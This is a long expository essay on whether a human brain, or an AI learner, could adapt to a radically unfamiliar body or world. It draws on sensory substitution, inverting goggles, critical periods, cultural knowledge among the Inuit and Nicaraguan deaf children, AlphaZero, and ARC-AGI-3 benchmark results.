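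Trained users of such devices can recognise objects, avoid obstacles and even identify faces, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. Bach-y-Rita reported in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that blind people could catch a ball rolling across a table. Yet few blind people use the devices in everyday life, partly because using them takes so much effort. One reason may be the limited capacity of the substitute sense, which *Designing sensory-substitution devices* describes as a severe constraint. The dental chair had only 400 vibrators, whereas the optic nerve has about a million fibres. When White and colleagues asked people which way a checkerboard was tilted, experienced blind users were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for sighted people looking at a screen. A brain in an octopus might likewise learn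 to interpret its new senses but still use them too slowly to catch a crab.

### Upside-down vision

In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down and swapped left and right. He saw only a small area, through one eye, and wore patches at night. At first he reached and stepped in the wrong direction, and taps seemed to drip upwards. By the end of a week, he had moments when the world looked upright.

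Later experiments at Innsbruck produced a stronger claim. *The world is upside down* (Sachse et al., 2017) describes three typical stages. For the first three days, people saw everything upside down and made many mistakes, such as stepping over a lamp that was on the ceiling. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly look upright when they traced its shape with their fingers. From the sixth day, they reportedly saw the world upright all the time and moved normally. Some rode motorbikes and went on ski tours. When they took the goggles off, everything looked upside down again for a few minutes.

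Researchers in Frankfurt tried to reproduce this in the late 1990s. Four men, three of them from the research team, wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. By the third day they could walk without a stick, and later they cycled and found their way around a crowded department store. But none said his vision had turned upright.

The researchers also used a test that didn't depend on the men's descriptions. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a hollow. If the men's vision had turned upright, they should have judged the discs as they had before the experiment. Three kept seeing bumps and hollows the wrong way round, and the fourth's answers became ambiguous from the fifth day. Brain scans of three of the men showed no change in how the early visual areas mapped the scene.

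The Frankfurt results are good evidence against a complete reversal within ten days, at least in those four men. They don't rule one out in Ivo Kohler, one of the Innsbruck researchers, who wore reversing glasses for 124 days. Degenaar wore left-right reversing glasses himself, and in *Through the inverting glass* (2014) he says he thinks the dispute arises partly from treating vision as a picture in the head. He proposes studying in more detail how seeing and moving fit together.

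For the octopus case, whether people could act in the world matters more than how it looked to them, and both sides agree that they could. But on their last day, the Frankfurt men still took twice as long as normal to build models from blocks. The goggles also changed vision by one simple rule and left the rest of the body unchanged. Keating and colleagues found that adults with one ear blocked can also relearn to locate sounds with training, either by recalibrating how they compare sound between their ears or by relying on the unblocked ear.

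Cats did much worse in a similar experiment. When researchers surgically rotated the eyes of kittens and adult cats, neither learned to compensate. Within a few days the animals almost stopped using their sight, and cells in their visual cortex became much less responsive. Restoring normal vision reversed these changes in adult cats but not in kittens. A rotated scene contains the same information as an upright one, and a computer could correct it with a few lines of code. So a brain can fail to adapt even to a simple, regular change, and being young doesn't always help.

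The evidence from monkeys is ambiguous. After monkeys wore left-right reversing prisms for six weeks, 43 of 119 cells recorded in their visual cortex responded to both sides of the scene instead of only one. Sachse and colleagues cite this as evidence of adaptation. But those cells responded equally to edges at any angle and moving in any direction, so they may simply have been working less well.

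### Growing up without normal sight

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens just before it would have opened and kept it closed for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens saw very poorly with that eye, and most of the cells in the affected visual cortex responded only to the other one. Closing an adult cat's eye had a much smaller effect. Biologists call the time when experience has this unusually strong influence a critical period.

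A brain with a critical period resembles a coin predictor that learns freely from the first hundred flips and then hardly changes its predictions, unlike either of the predictors that Yudkowsky compared with the motor cortex. Such a brain could do very well in an unfamiliar world if it arrived early enough, but badly if it arrived a few years later.

The kitten result needs some qualification. Makin and Krakauer say that many cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes from the beginning, so the open eye didn't have to take over cells that had never responded to it. They also cite later work in which kittens recovered much of their lost sight after using both eyes together.

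Human evidence comes from Project Prakash, led by Pawan Sinha of MIT, which finds children in India who have been blind from birth with treatable conditions such as cataracts. It had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on more than 400 when *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* appeared. The treated children are unusual learners because they already know the world well through touch and hearing but are only beginning to learn to see.

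In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and their colleagues used the project to investigate the 17th-century philosopher William Molyneux's question of whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye a shape known only by touch. Soon after surgery, five patients aged 8 to 17 could tell objects apart by sight, but did little better than chance at matching an object they had felt to one they saw. Those the researchers retested improved greatly, in one case within a week.

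More basic vision can also improve. In 2014 Amy Kalia, Sinha and others reported gains in contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint patterns, in patients who had been blind for 8 to 17 years. Some improved faster than infants normally do. But children treated by the project often don't gain normal sharpness of vision. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that ordinary schools refused to admit several of them, partly because they still saw poorly and weren't used to print.

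Many of these children weren't completely blind before surgery. For example, *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* tested five patients aged 7 to 20, and four could see well enough to attempt the task before their operations. Even a little early light might have helped preserve their ability to learn, so it is hard to say how much a person with no visual experience could gain.

Adults given artificial sight may also need years to use it fully. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* (Saltzmann and Stiles, 2025) studied 11 people with a retinal implant. Those who had used the implant for longer were better at matching shapes they saw to shapes they felt, up to about three and a half years of use. Beyond that, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

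A human brain moved into an octopus at birth would have the advantage of arriving before its critical periods had ended. An adult's brain would lack that advantage, though it would have other abilities to compensate. The danger for the newborn is that critical periods can make bad habits permanent as well as good ones, as they seem to have done in the kittens with rotated eyes.

### Extra thumbs and third arms

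In the octopus problem, the brain must learn to move a new body as well as use new senses. The designer Dani Clode created the Third Thumb, a robotic thumb worn beside the little finger and controlled by pressing with the big toes. In a 2021 experiment, Makin's laboratory trained 20 people to use it over five days. They learned to do two-handed tasks with one hand, and could still control the thumb while doing arithmetic or wearing a blindfold. Their brain activity for the fingers of that hand became less distinct from one finger to another, though the change seemed to fade within a week or so.

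The thumb is also easy to start using. Makin, Clode and their colleagues later offered it to 596 visitors aged 3 to 96 at a science exhibition, and 98% moved objects with it within the first minute.

Virtual reality can give people stranger bodies. In a 2015 experiment, Andrea Stevenson Won and colleagues gave people a virtual third arm that grew from the chest and moved when they turned their wrists. With practice, these people hit more targets than people with two virtual arms. In another part of the experiment, when leg movements became more useful than arm movements, people learned to move their legs more.

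In both cases, the wearers controlled the new limb by moving an old one. They already knew how to press their toes and turn their wrists, so they only had to learn what those movements now did. The results support Yudkowsky's point about the console, but they don't show that the motor cortex could control a new arm without reusing existing movements.

Brain-computer experiments come a little closer. The Association of American Universities describes one in which animals learned to change the pitch of a tone by altering the activity of cells in their cortex, and got a reward when they did it correctly. José Carmena, one of the researchers, thinks the same learning circuit may operate throughout the cortex. Nothing in the animals' evolution had prepared them to control a tone this way, though a single tone is far simpler to control than eight arms.

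There is also evidence that the brain's map of the body is fairly rigid. Makin and Krakauer say this map is largely in place by birth, even though the womb gives a baby little room to practise. They also describe mice that had a stroke in the patch of cortex that responds to one whisker. Nearby cells that already responded to that whisker became more active, but only after researchers plucked out all the other whiskers. Cells tuned to other whiskers didn't switch to it. If human brains work in the same way, a missing or altered limb may lead the brain to strengthen old connections without forming the right new ones.

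People born with unusual bodies are in some ways better evidence than adults wearing devices. Some people born without arms learn to eat and write with their feet. In 2019 Carsten Mehring and colleagues studied a mother and son born with six fingers on each hand. Both could move the extra fingers independently and do some tasks with one hand that other people need two for. Their brains had learned from infancy to control the extra fingers, but these fingers had their own muscles and nerves and closely resembled parts that human brains normally control.

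### A fourth dimension

Experiments suggest that people can learn to find their way around in four dimensions to some extent, although Chollet held that they are effectively unable to. In 2008 Tyson Aflalo and Michael Graziano had people practise in a computer-generated maze with four dimensions of space. After following a winding corridor to its end, people could learn to point back toward the start, which was out of sight. This required keeping track of distances and turns in all four dimensions.

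A year later, Michael Ambinder, Ranxiao Frances Wang and colleagues showed people four-dimensional shapes in virtual reality and asked them to judge lengths and angles. The participants took account of the fourth dimension with little practice and no feedback. But their sense of the shapes was primitive and short-lived, and nobody has shown that an adult can become as fluent in four dimensions as in three.

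Both experiments show that adults can learn some four-dimensional geometry. But the participants saw only a computer's version of that space, while their eyes and muscles still worked in three dimensions. They also already knew a good deal about space. A child raised in a four-dimensional world would need a four-dimensional body, and would have to learn to move it without first mastering ordinary space.

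### How close these cases come to an octopus

An octopus's arm can bend at any point along its length, so it can move in far more ways than a human arm can. The octopus doesn't have to control all of this from its head, because about two-thirds of its nerve cells are in its arms, which can carry out many movements by themselves. The test would be very different depending on whether those cells stay, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. If they stay, the human brain might only have to send rough commands, such as "reach over there", but otherwise it would have to coordinate eight flexible arms through a nervous system built for jointed limbs.

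The rewired ferrets are closest to the octopus case in timing, because they were rewired almost at birth. They are strong evidence that a young sensory cortex can learn from signals it didn't evolve to receive. But they still had ferret bodies and didn't have to learn any new way of moving. The Third Thumb and the virtual arm required new movements, but only from people who had already mastered their own bodies. The six-fingered family combined an early start with a changed body, though the change was small. No experiment has given a newborn a radically different body and new senses at the same time.

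It would be risky to assume from these successes that a brain could make all these adaptations at once, because people often used an intact sense to learn an altered one. In Innsbruck, people felt objects with their hands until the upside-down view began to look right. Users of the dental chair moved the camera with familiar muscles, and the newly sighted children could check what they saw against what they touched. A human brain in an octopus's body would have no familiar sense or limb to rely on. A human baby's senses and limbs are uncalibrated at first too, but its reflexes and nerves evolved to work with them.

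Every subject in these experiments also lived under ordinary physics, including those who explored a four-dimensional maze on a screen. Dropped objects still fell, and each movement had much the same effect from one day to the next. The results are therefore some evidence about the octopus case, but very little about a human brain in a universe with different physical laws.

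## How much of human ability comes from prior knowledge and culture

An adult who puts on inverting goggles still knows what doors and ladders are for. People take this kind of knowledge into every new setting, and it can make them look like better learners than they are. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by giving people a simple video game and then disguising what was in it.

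### A video game without clues

The player uses the arrow keys to move a figure along platforms and up ladders. The figure must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Dying sends it back to the start. The researchers asked players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal. They recruited 120 people online for each version, allowed them 30 minutes, and let each person play only one version. Every version had the same layout and shortest route.

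| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Whole screen turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
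| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first. With plain blocks instead of pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. The pictures had helped people guess the goal as well as the dangers.

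With all the visual clues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because of the dropouts and the time limit, the 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version was.

Dubey and colleagues expected the disguises to make no difference to a reinforcement learning agent, which had never seen a key or a ladder. The full game was too hard for the agents of 2018, so the researchers used a smaller one and an agent with a built-in reward for exploring. It needed about four million actions to finish, and about as many after the pictures were changed. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the platforms made no significant difference either. But when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, the agent needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers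 attributed this to its convolutional network, a design that treats similar patches of an image in the same way. The agent therefore had a prior from its design, before it had learned anything about games.

People kept a large advantage even without visual clues. In the smaller game, they made about 3,000 inputs a minute, which comes to about 60,000 in 20 minutes, far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. But the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a figure left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with the clues hidden, gravity reversed and the keys scrambled. They found it extremely hard themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

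"Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games" ranks the expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring as the most useful prior, followed by the expectation that similar-looking things behave alike. Babies seem to acquire these at about two months and three to five months, but can't quickly recognise particular objects, or tell a safe step from a cliff, until around 18 months or later. This fits the idea of core knowledge, but the ranking is uncertain because some versions of the game hid several kinds of information at once. The version that hid objects among decoys also hid their meanings, and the version in which things of the same kind looked different also disguised the platforms. Compared with the version each built on, hiding objects added 3.4 minutes, hiding similarity 2.9, disguising platforms 2.9 and hiding meanings 2.5, so the differences are small. The results also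 can't show which expectations were inborn, because all the players had years of experience.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another simple game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Explorers who starved

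In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to find a route through the Arctic to the Pacific. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe the expedition as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died (129, according to Boyd's *Culture*), mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived around the island for centuries.

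The men would have had a lot to learn. To catch a seal in winter, an Inuit hunter first had to find a hole in the ice where seals came up to breathe. He opened it, sniffed to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler. Then he covered most of the hole, left a bit of down over the gap and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line of braided sinew, so he could hold on to the seal until it tired. Boyd and colleagues describe similarly detailed methods for making clothes, lamps, snow houses and bows, and doubt that anyone could work all of this out alone.

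Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, tells a similar story about Australia. In 1860 Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior, and ran out of food on the way back. They became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* In a public lecture, *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Henrich says the explorers could not fish or hunt, and lived on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless properly prepared. Burke and Wills died. *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), a review of Henrich's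 book of the same name, reports that their companion John King survived only because he made contact with Aboriginal people.

These cases are uncontrolled. The explorers were often ill as well as hungry, and Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. There were also more than a hundred of them, trying to live where the Inuit lived in small groups. Disasters become more famous than expeditions that coped, so the sample may be biased. The explorers were also adults from other cultures, so their stories show that adults' knowledge may not transfer, but they don't show how a newborn would develop. The comparison with Amundsen is still informative, because he went to the same place and survived with the help of people who knew how to live there.

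Another case from Boyd and colleagues avoids some of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they had no examples to copy. For about 40 years they couldn't reinvent the tools, even though they remembered them, had spent their lives in the Arctic and had plenty of fish in the streams. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit took them up at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

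### Reasoning and copying

Boyd and colleagues conclude that people succeed in so many habitats mainly because of cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Chollet makes a similar claim, that most human ability is stored in civilisation. But this knowledge can only build up if people can add to it as well as copy it.

Boyd and colleagues explain why with a simple evolutionary model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right way of hunting yields 10 units of food and that working it out uses up 3, so someone who learns alone ends up with 7. Someone who copies avoids that loss, and gets 10 if the copied method still suits local conditions and nothing if it doesn't. While copiers are rare, they do better than learners, so copying spreads. But then people increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they copy is out of date. Copying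 stops spreading when it works only 70% of the time, because copiers then also average 7, which leaves the population no better off than if nobody had copied.

Culture improves on this only if copying helps people create better knowledge. They might solve easy problems themselves and copy solutions to hard ones, make small changes to what they copy, or imitate the most successful person. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, tried to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. He attached a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and often came loose. Younger hunters copied him but made poor rudders, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. The rudders worked well there, and other hunters gradually improved them over the next 50 years.

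Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, gives more credit to individual reasoning about cause and effect. In his example, Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon had smoked out an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened at the surface for the knot. When they heard it, he marked the place, broke off the vine at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it along the ground to show where to dig. They found the armadillo on their next attempt. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of their methods and improvised others. He also accepts that the Inuit depended on parkas, kayaks and harpoons far more than on any bodily adaptation to cold.

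The two sides therefore agree that people both reason and copy, but they differ over how well people need to understand what they copy. Boyd and colleagues describe women in Fiji who avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, though the women give quite different reasons for the custom. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copied even the steps that plainly did nothing, while chimpanzees mostly skipped them. The chimpanzees did better with the box, but skipping steps can be dangerous with a food like bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide and has to be soaked and toasted thoroughly. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that harmful amounts can remain after the root has stopped tasting bitter, so a cook who relied on taste might stop too soon.

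In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) tested reasoning and copying together by having people and simple computer programs build virtual objects. People's reasoning was important to how much they invented. But groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected. Groups also put in more total hours of work than one person, so some of their advantage may have come from effort instead of shared ideas.

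### Toddlers and apes

If much of human ability comes from culture, human brains may differ from those of other apes mainly in how well they absorb it. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but had not been to school. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on every task.

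| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone is trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

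The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Much of the social gap came from a single task, copying a demonstrated solution, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social average. Without that task, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on the physical tasks that required understanding a hidden cause. People's real advantage might therefore be in reasoning about things they can't see, including other people's intentions.

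Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies like this one compare apes and children who differ in more than species. The apes were in cages and the children weren't, and the apes ranged from 3 to 21 years old, while the children were all two. Most importantly, the children had spent their lives with people who pointed at things and handed them over, whereas most captive apes had much less practice at this. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised in human homes or similar surroundings did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They reported that the children were shyer in the tests than the apes, and that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did worse with a human partner than with another ape.

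In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes overall. Either apes are no better than monkeys at the skills tested, or the tasks are too crude to detect the difference. If the tasks are too crude, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak evidence of equal ability.

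If Herrmann and colleagues are right, a human newborn's main advantage over a chimpanzee is an inherited talent for learning from other people, which a human brain in an octopus could not use if there were no people around. Their critics doubt that humans inherit such a talent and point to upbringing instead, which makes ability depend even more on the environment.

### Children without company or language

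Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Chollet wrote that the feral children he cited became "effectively animals" and could not learn language when they returned, though he admitted the evidence was scarce.

Evidence from children who grew up in isolation is hard to interpret. There are few cases, and nobody could ethically create more. These children have usually also suffered neglect or abuse, and either could harm a developing brain. Some may have had a disability from birth, which might be why their parents hid or abandoned them. Nobody tested the children beforehand, so researchers can't tell what isolation itself did. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that young monkeys raised in isolation also became severely disturbed, so some of the damage in children probably has nothing to do with missing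 human culture.

Yudkowsky argues in his MIRI reply that children faced no selection pressure to cope without company, which would still apply even if isolation alone did cause the damage. Such pressure might have produced a solution. For example, he suggests that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, the eye might have evolved to send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. The lack of an evolved solution also doesn't mean that none is possible, since no animal has wheels or steel bones, but engineers use wheels and steel.

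His argument explains why isolated children might fail even if human brains could in principle do without company. But it gives no reason to expect the newborn in the octopus to do better, because that newborn would have the brain that evolution actually produced.

Deaf children in hearing families are better evidence, because many have had food, affection and company but no language they could perceive. They often invent gestures, called home signs. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that home signs can have a regular word order that the children's mothers don't use. It also mentions a deaf child who learned American Sign Language only from parents who signed it badly, but who consistently followed rules that the parents followed only some of the time. So a single child can add structure that is missing from the examples around it.

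But no one is known to have created a complete language alone. Home signers have no one to develop their signs with, because their hearing relatives never use the signs with each other. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* found that deaf Nicaraguan adults with only home signs had not learned to recognise when someone else believes something untrue, despite a lifetime of watching people interact.

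### The deaf children of Nicaragua

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other, and no sign language existed there. Then a school for deaf children opened in Managua, and by 1983 it and a vocational school had more than 400 deaf students. The teachers taught lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success, but let the children gesture on the buses and in the playground. The children began to share signs, and each year's new arrivals learned from those already there. Within about two decades they had a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

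Senghas and Coppola asked 24 signers to retell a cartoon to find out who was adding the grammar. In many sign languages, making two signs in the same direction shows that they concern the same person. If a signer makes "see" and "pay" toward the left, the person seen is also the person paid. Signers who joined the community after 1983 used direction this way 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for those who joined earlier. The increase came from those who had joined by the age of ten. They had added to the language they learned from older signers, even though the later group had been signing for only 8 years on average and the earlier group for 14.

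The study was small, with about four people in each combination of age and date of arrival. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, found a similar pattern with a different test, in which people described movements such as rolling down a hill. Nicaraguans who could hear always showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture as they spoke. Deaf signers who joined before 1984 separated the two into consecutive signs in 27% of their descriptions. Those who joined in the next ten years did so in 78%, and later arrivals in 73%.

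Separate signs are less like the event, and "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that one thing happened after the other. But signers can recombine separate signs to describe things nobody has described before. Some signers put one sign inside another, as in "roll, descend, roll", to show that both happened at once. The hearing people never did this when they gestured, so the children can't have copied it from them.

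The signers who started the language never fully adopted the later changes, because they were already adolescents when younger children introduced them. Senghas and Coppola think this may explain why nobody invents a whole language alone. Children may be able to do it, but they grow up before they can finish. In a community, younger children can continue where older ones stop, so together they have enough time to create a language.

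These children lacked only one part of human culture. They had families, a school that brought them together and the gestures of hearing people to draw on, so they don't show what children could do with no cultural inheritance. But they are much better evidence than isolated children, because there were hundreds of them and researchers could test them directly. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes another new sign language, Cena, which arose in a single village.

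### A lone brain and a founding population

The brain, the group and inherited knowledge are each of little use without the others, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of human ability comes from each. The Nicaraguan children needed each other to build a language, but chimpanzees also live in groups and have never built one. Franklin's men had each other and a library, but the knowledge in it was suited to a different environment. The Polar Inuit had skills suited to the Arctic, but lost some of them when too few people could pass them on.

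A single mind in a strange world can use only what it arrives with and what it learns in one lifetime. A founding population can also divide up the search for food, copy whoever does best and pass its discoveries on to its children. People settled the Arctic with nobody there to teach the first arrivals, but they took thousands of years to spread north from the tropics and could adapt their methods at each stage. As Yudkowsky says, humanity must have taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". This history is good reason to think that a human population can build up the knowledge it needs, but it doesn't show that one person could.

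The octopus case is therefore at least two transfer tests, one of an individual and one of a group over many generations. If one newborn human brain died in an octopus's body, we would learn little about what a thousand could do over many generations. If the thousand succeeded, it would be partly because they were a group, and any one of them might still have failed alone. The group's result would also depend on the body. Most octopuses live only a year or two, and the mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so human brains in octopus bodies would have almost no time to teach their young.

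## Whether AI systems can learn the rules of unfamiliar worlds

Nobody can raise a human newborn in an octopus's body, but AI researchers can train the same kind of learner from scratch in as many worlds as they like to see how many it can learn in. They can also put a finished model in a world that didn't exist during its training to see how well it can go on learning.

### One design in many worlds

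AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, could only play Go. Later in 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. Each network became stronger than the leading program for its game.

The engineers still programmed in the rules, so AlphaZero could work out where any sequence of moves would lead. They also decided how to present each board to the network, and set the amount of random experimentation according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They had to remove an assumption that AlphaGo Zero had relied on, that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. This is true in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. Two years later, DeepMind's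 MuZero learned the same three games and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules, though it still received the score and, in board games, a list of legal moves.

Transformers have an even wider range, though their inventors designed them for translating text. Alexander Rives and colleagues at Facebook trained one on 250 million protein sequences by having it guess hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It picked up information about which amino acids touch when a protein folds. Kaifeng Bi and colleagues at Huawei trained another on 39 years of global weather records, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of Europe's leading conventional model. But they first adapted the design so that it could treat the same pattern differently at different latitudes.

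This is good evidence that one kind of learner can learn in many environments. It is weaker evidence that it could learn in *any* orderly world, partly because researchers rarely publish papers about data their networks learned nothing from. Engineers also chose the goal and the form of the data, and could start again whenever training failed, while an octopus hatchling gets one attempt. These successes also don't show that trained systems can carry their abilities from one world to another; AlphaZero's chess network, for example, couldn't play Go.

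Networks trained on much less data do worse but can still solve many puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small transformer from random weights for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the puzzles in a public test set from ARC, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles, and 7% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It had learned from only about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples (but not the answers) in the test puzzles. Vakde says the training puzzles contain every concept the test requires, so the network may have learned something like core knowledge from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2. People still do far better. Two who tried the private puzzles of the original ARC scored 97% and 98%, according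 to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

A network can also predict its world well without finding the laws that govern it. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer from scratch on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. The planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is:

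*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers gave the network some further training on forces and then had it predict more of them. A network that had been using Newton's law should have predicted them well. Its predictions were poor, and the equation that best described them looked nothing like Newton's. The best equation also changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

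A learner could cope well in another universe, and deserve to be called intelligent, without discovering its physics. People threw spears for thousands of years before anyone knew the law of gravity, and Newton started from other people's astronomical records. Having only rules of thumb is still a real limitation, because they may not carry over to new problems as a law does.

### Games without instructions

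A trained model has already learned a great deal of human culture, so a test of how it copes in an unfamiliar world should make that culture as useless as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tried to do this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games that it launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the design.

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so there is always time to think. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics of the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

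Dubey and colleagues showed how much people rely on familiar pictures when they play a new game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has no keys, flowers, letters or numbers, and green never means "go". The designers assume that players have only core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can enclose other shapes, some things fall or bounce, and others seem to pursue goals.

The designers also tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needed a program of 1,000 lines, the games were too similar if a program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both. The designers had a program press buttons at random a million times to make sure that luck alone couldn't win any level after the first.

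The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they tried. At least two people completed each game. On the 25 games that the foundation has published, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

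*ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains that ARC Prize scores an AI system by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count and is now the median player's. A system can earn up to 115% on a level, so beating the baseline on a few levels can make up for falling short on another. A score of 100% therefore means roughly that the system finished every level about as efficiently as a median player.

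Counting actions measures only part of what Chollet means by skill-acquisition efficiency. The count includes the experience a player gains during the game, but not a person's earlier years of life or the billions of pages of text a model was trained on. The foundation tries to compensate by designing games that require only core knowledge, which people and models should both have. But a model may also have been trained on thousands of similar games.

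### From below 1% to 100%

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the best AI systems scored below 1%. It wrote at the time that an AI model's ability to reason, unlike a person's, was tied to its knowledge of a domain.

The scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July 2026 and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

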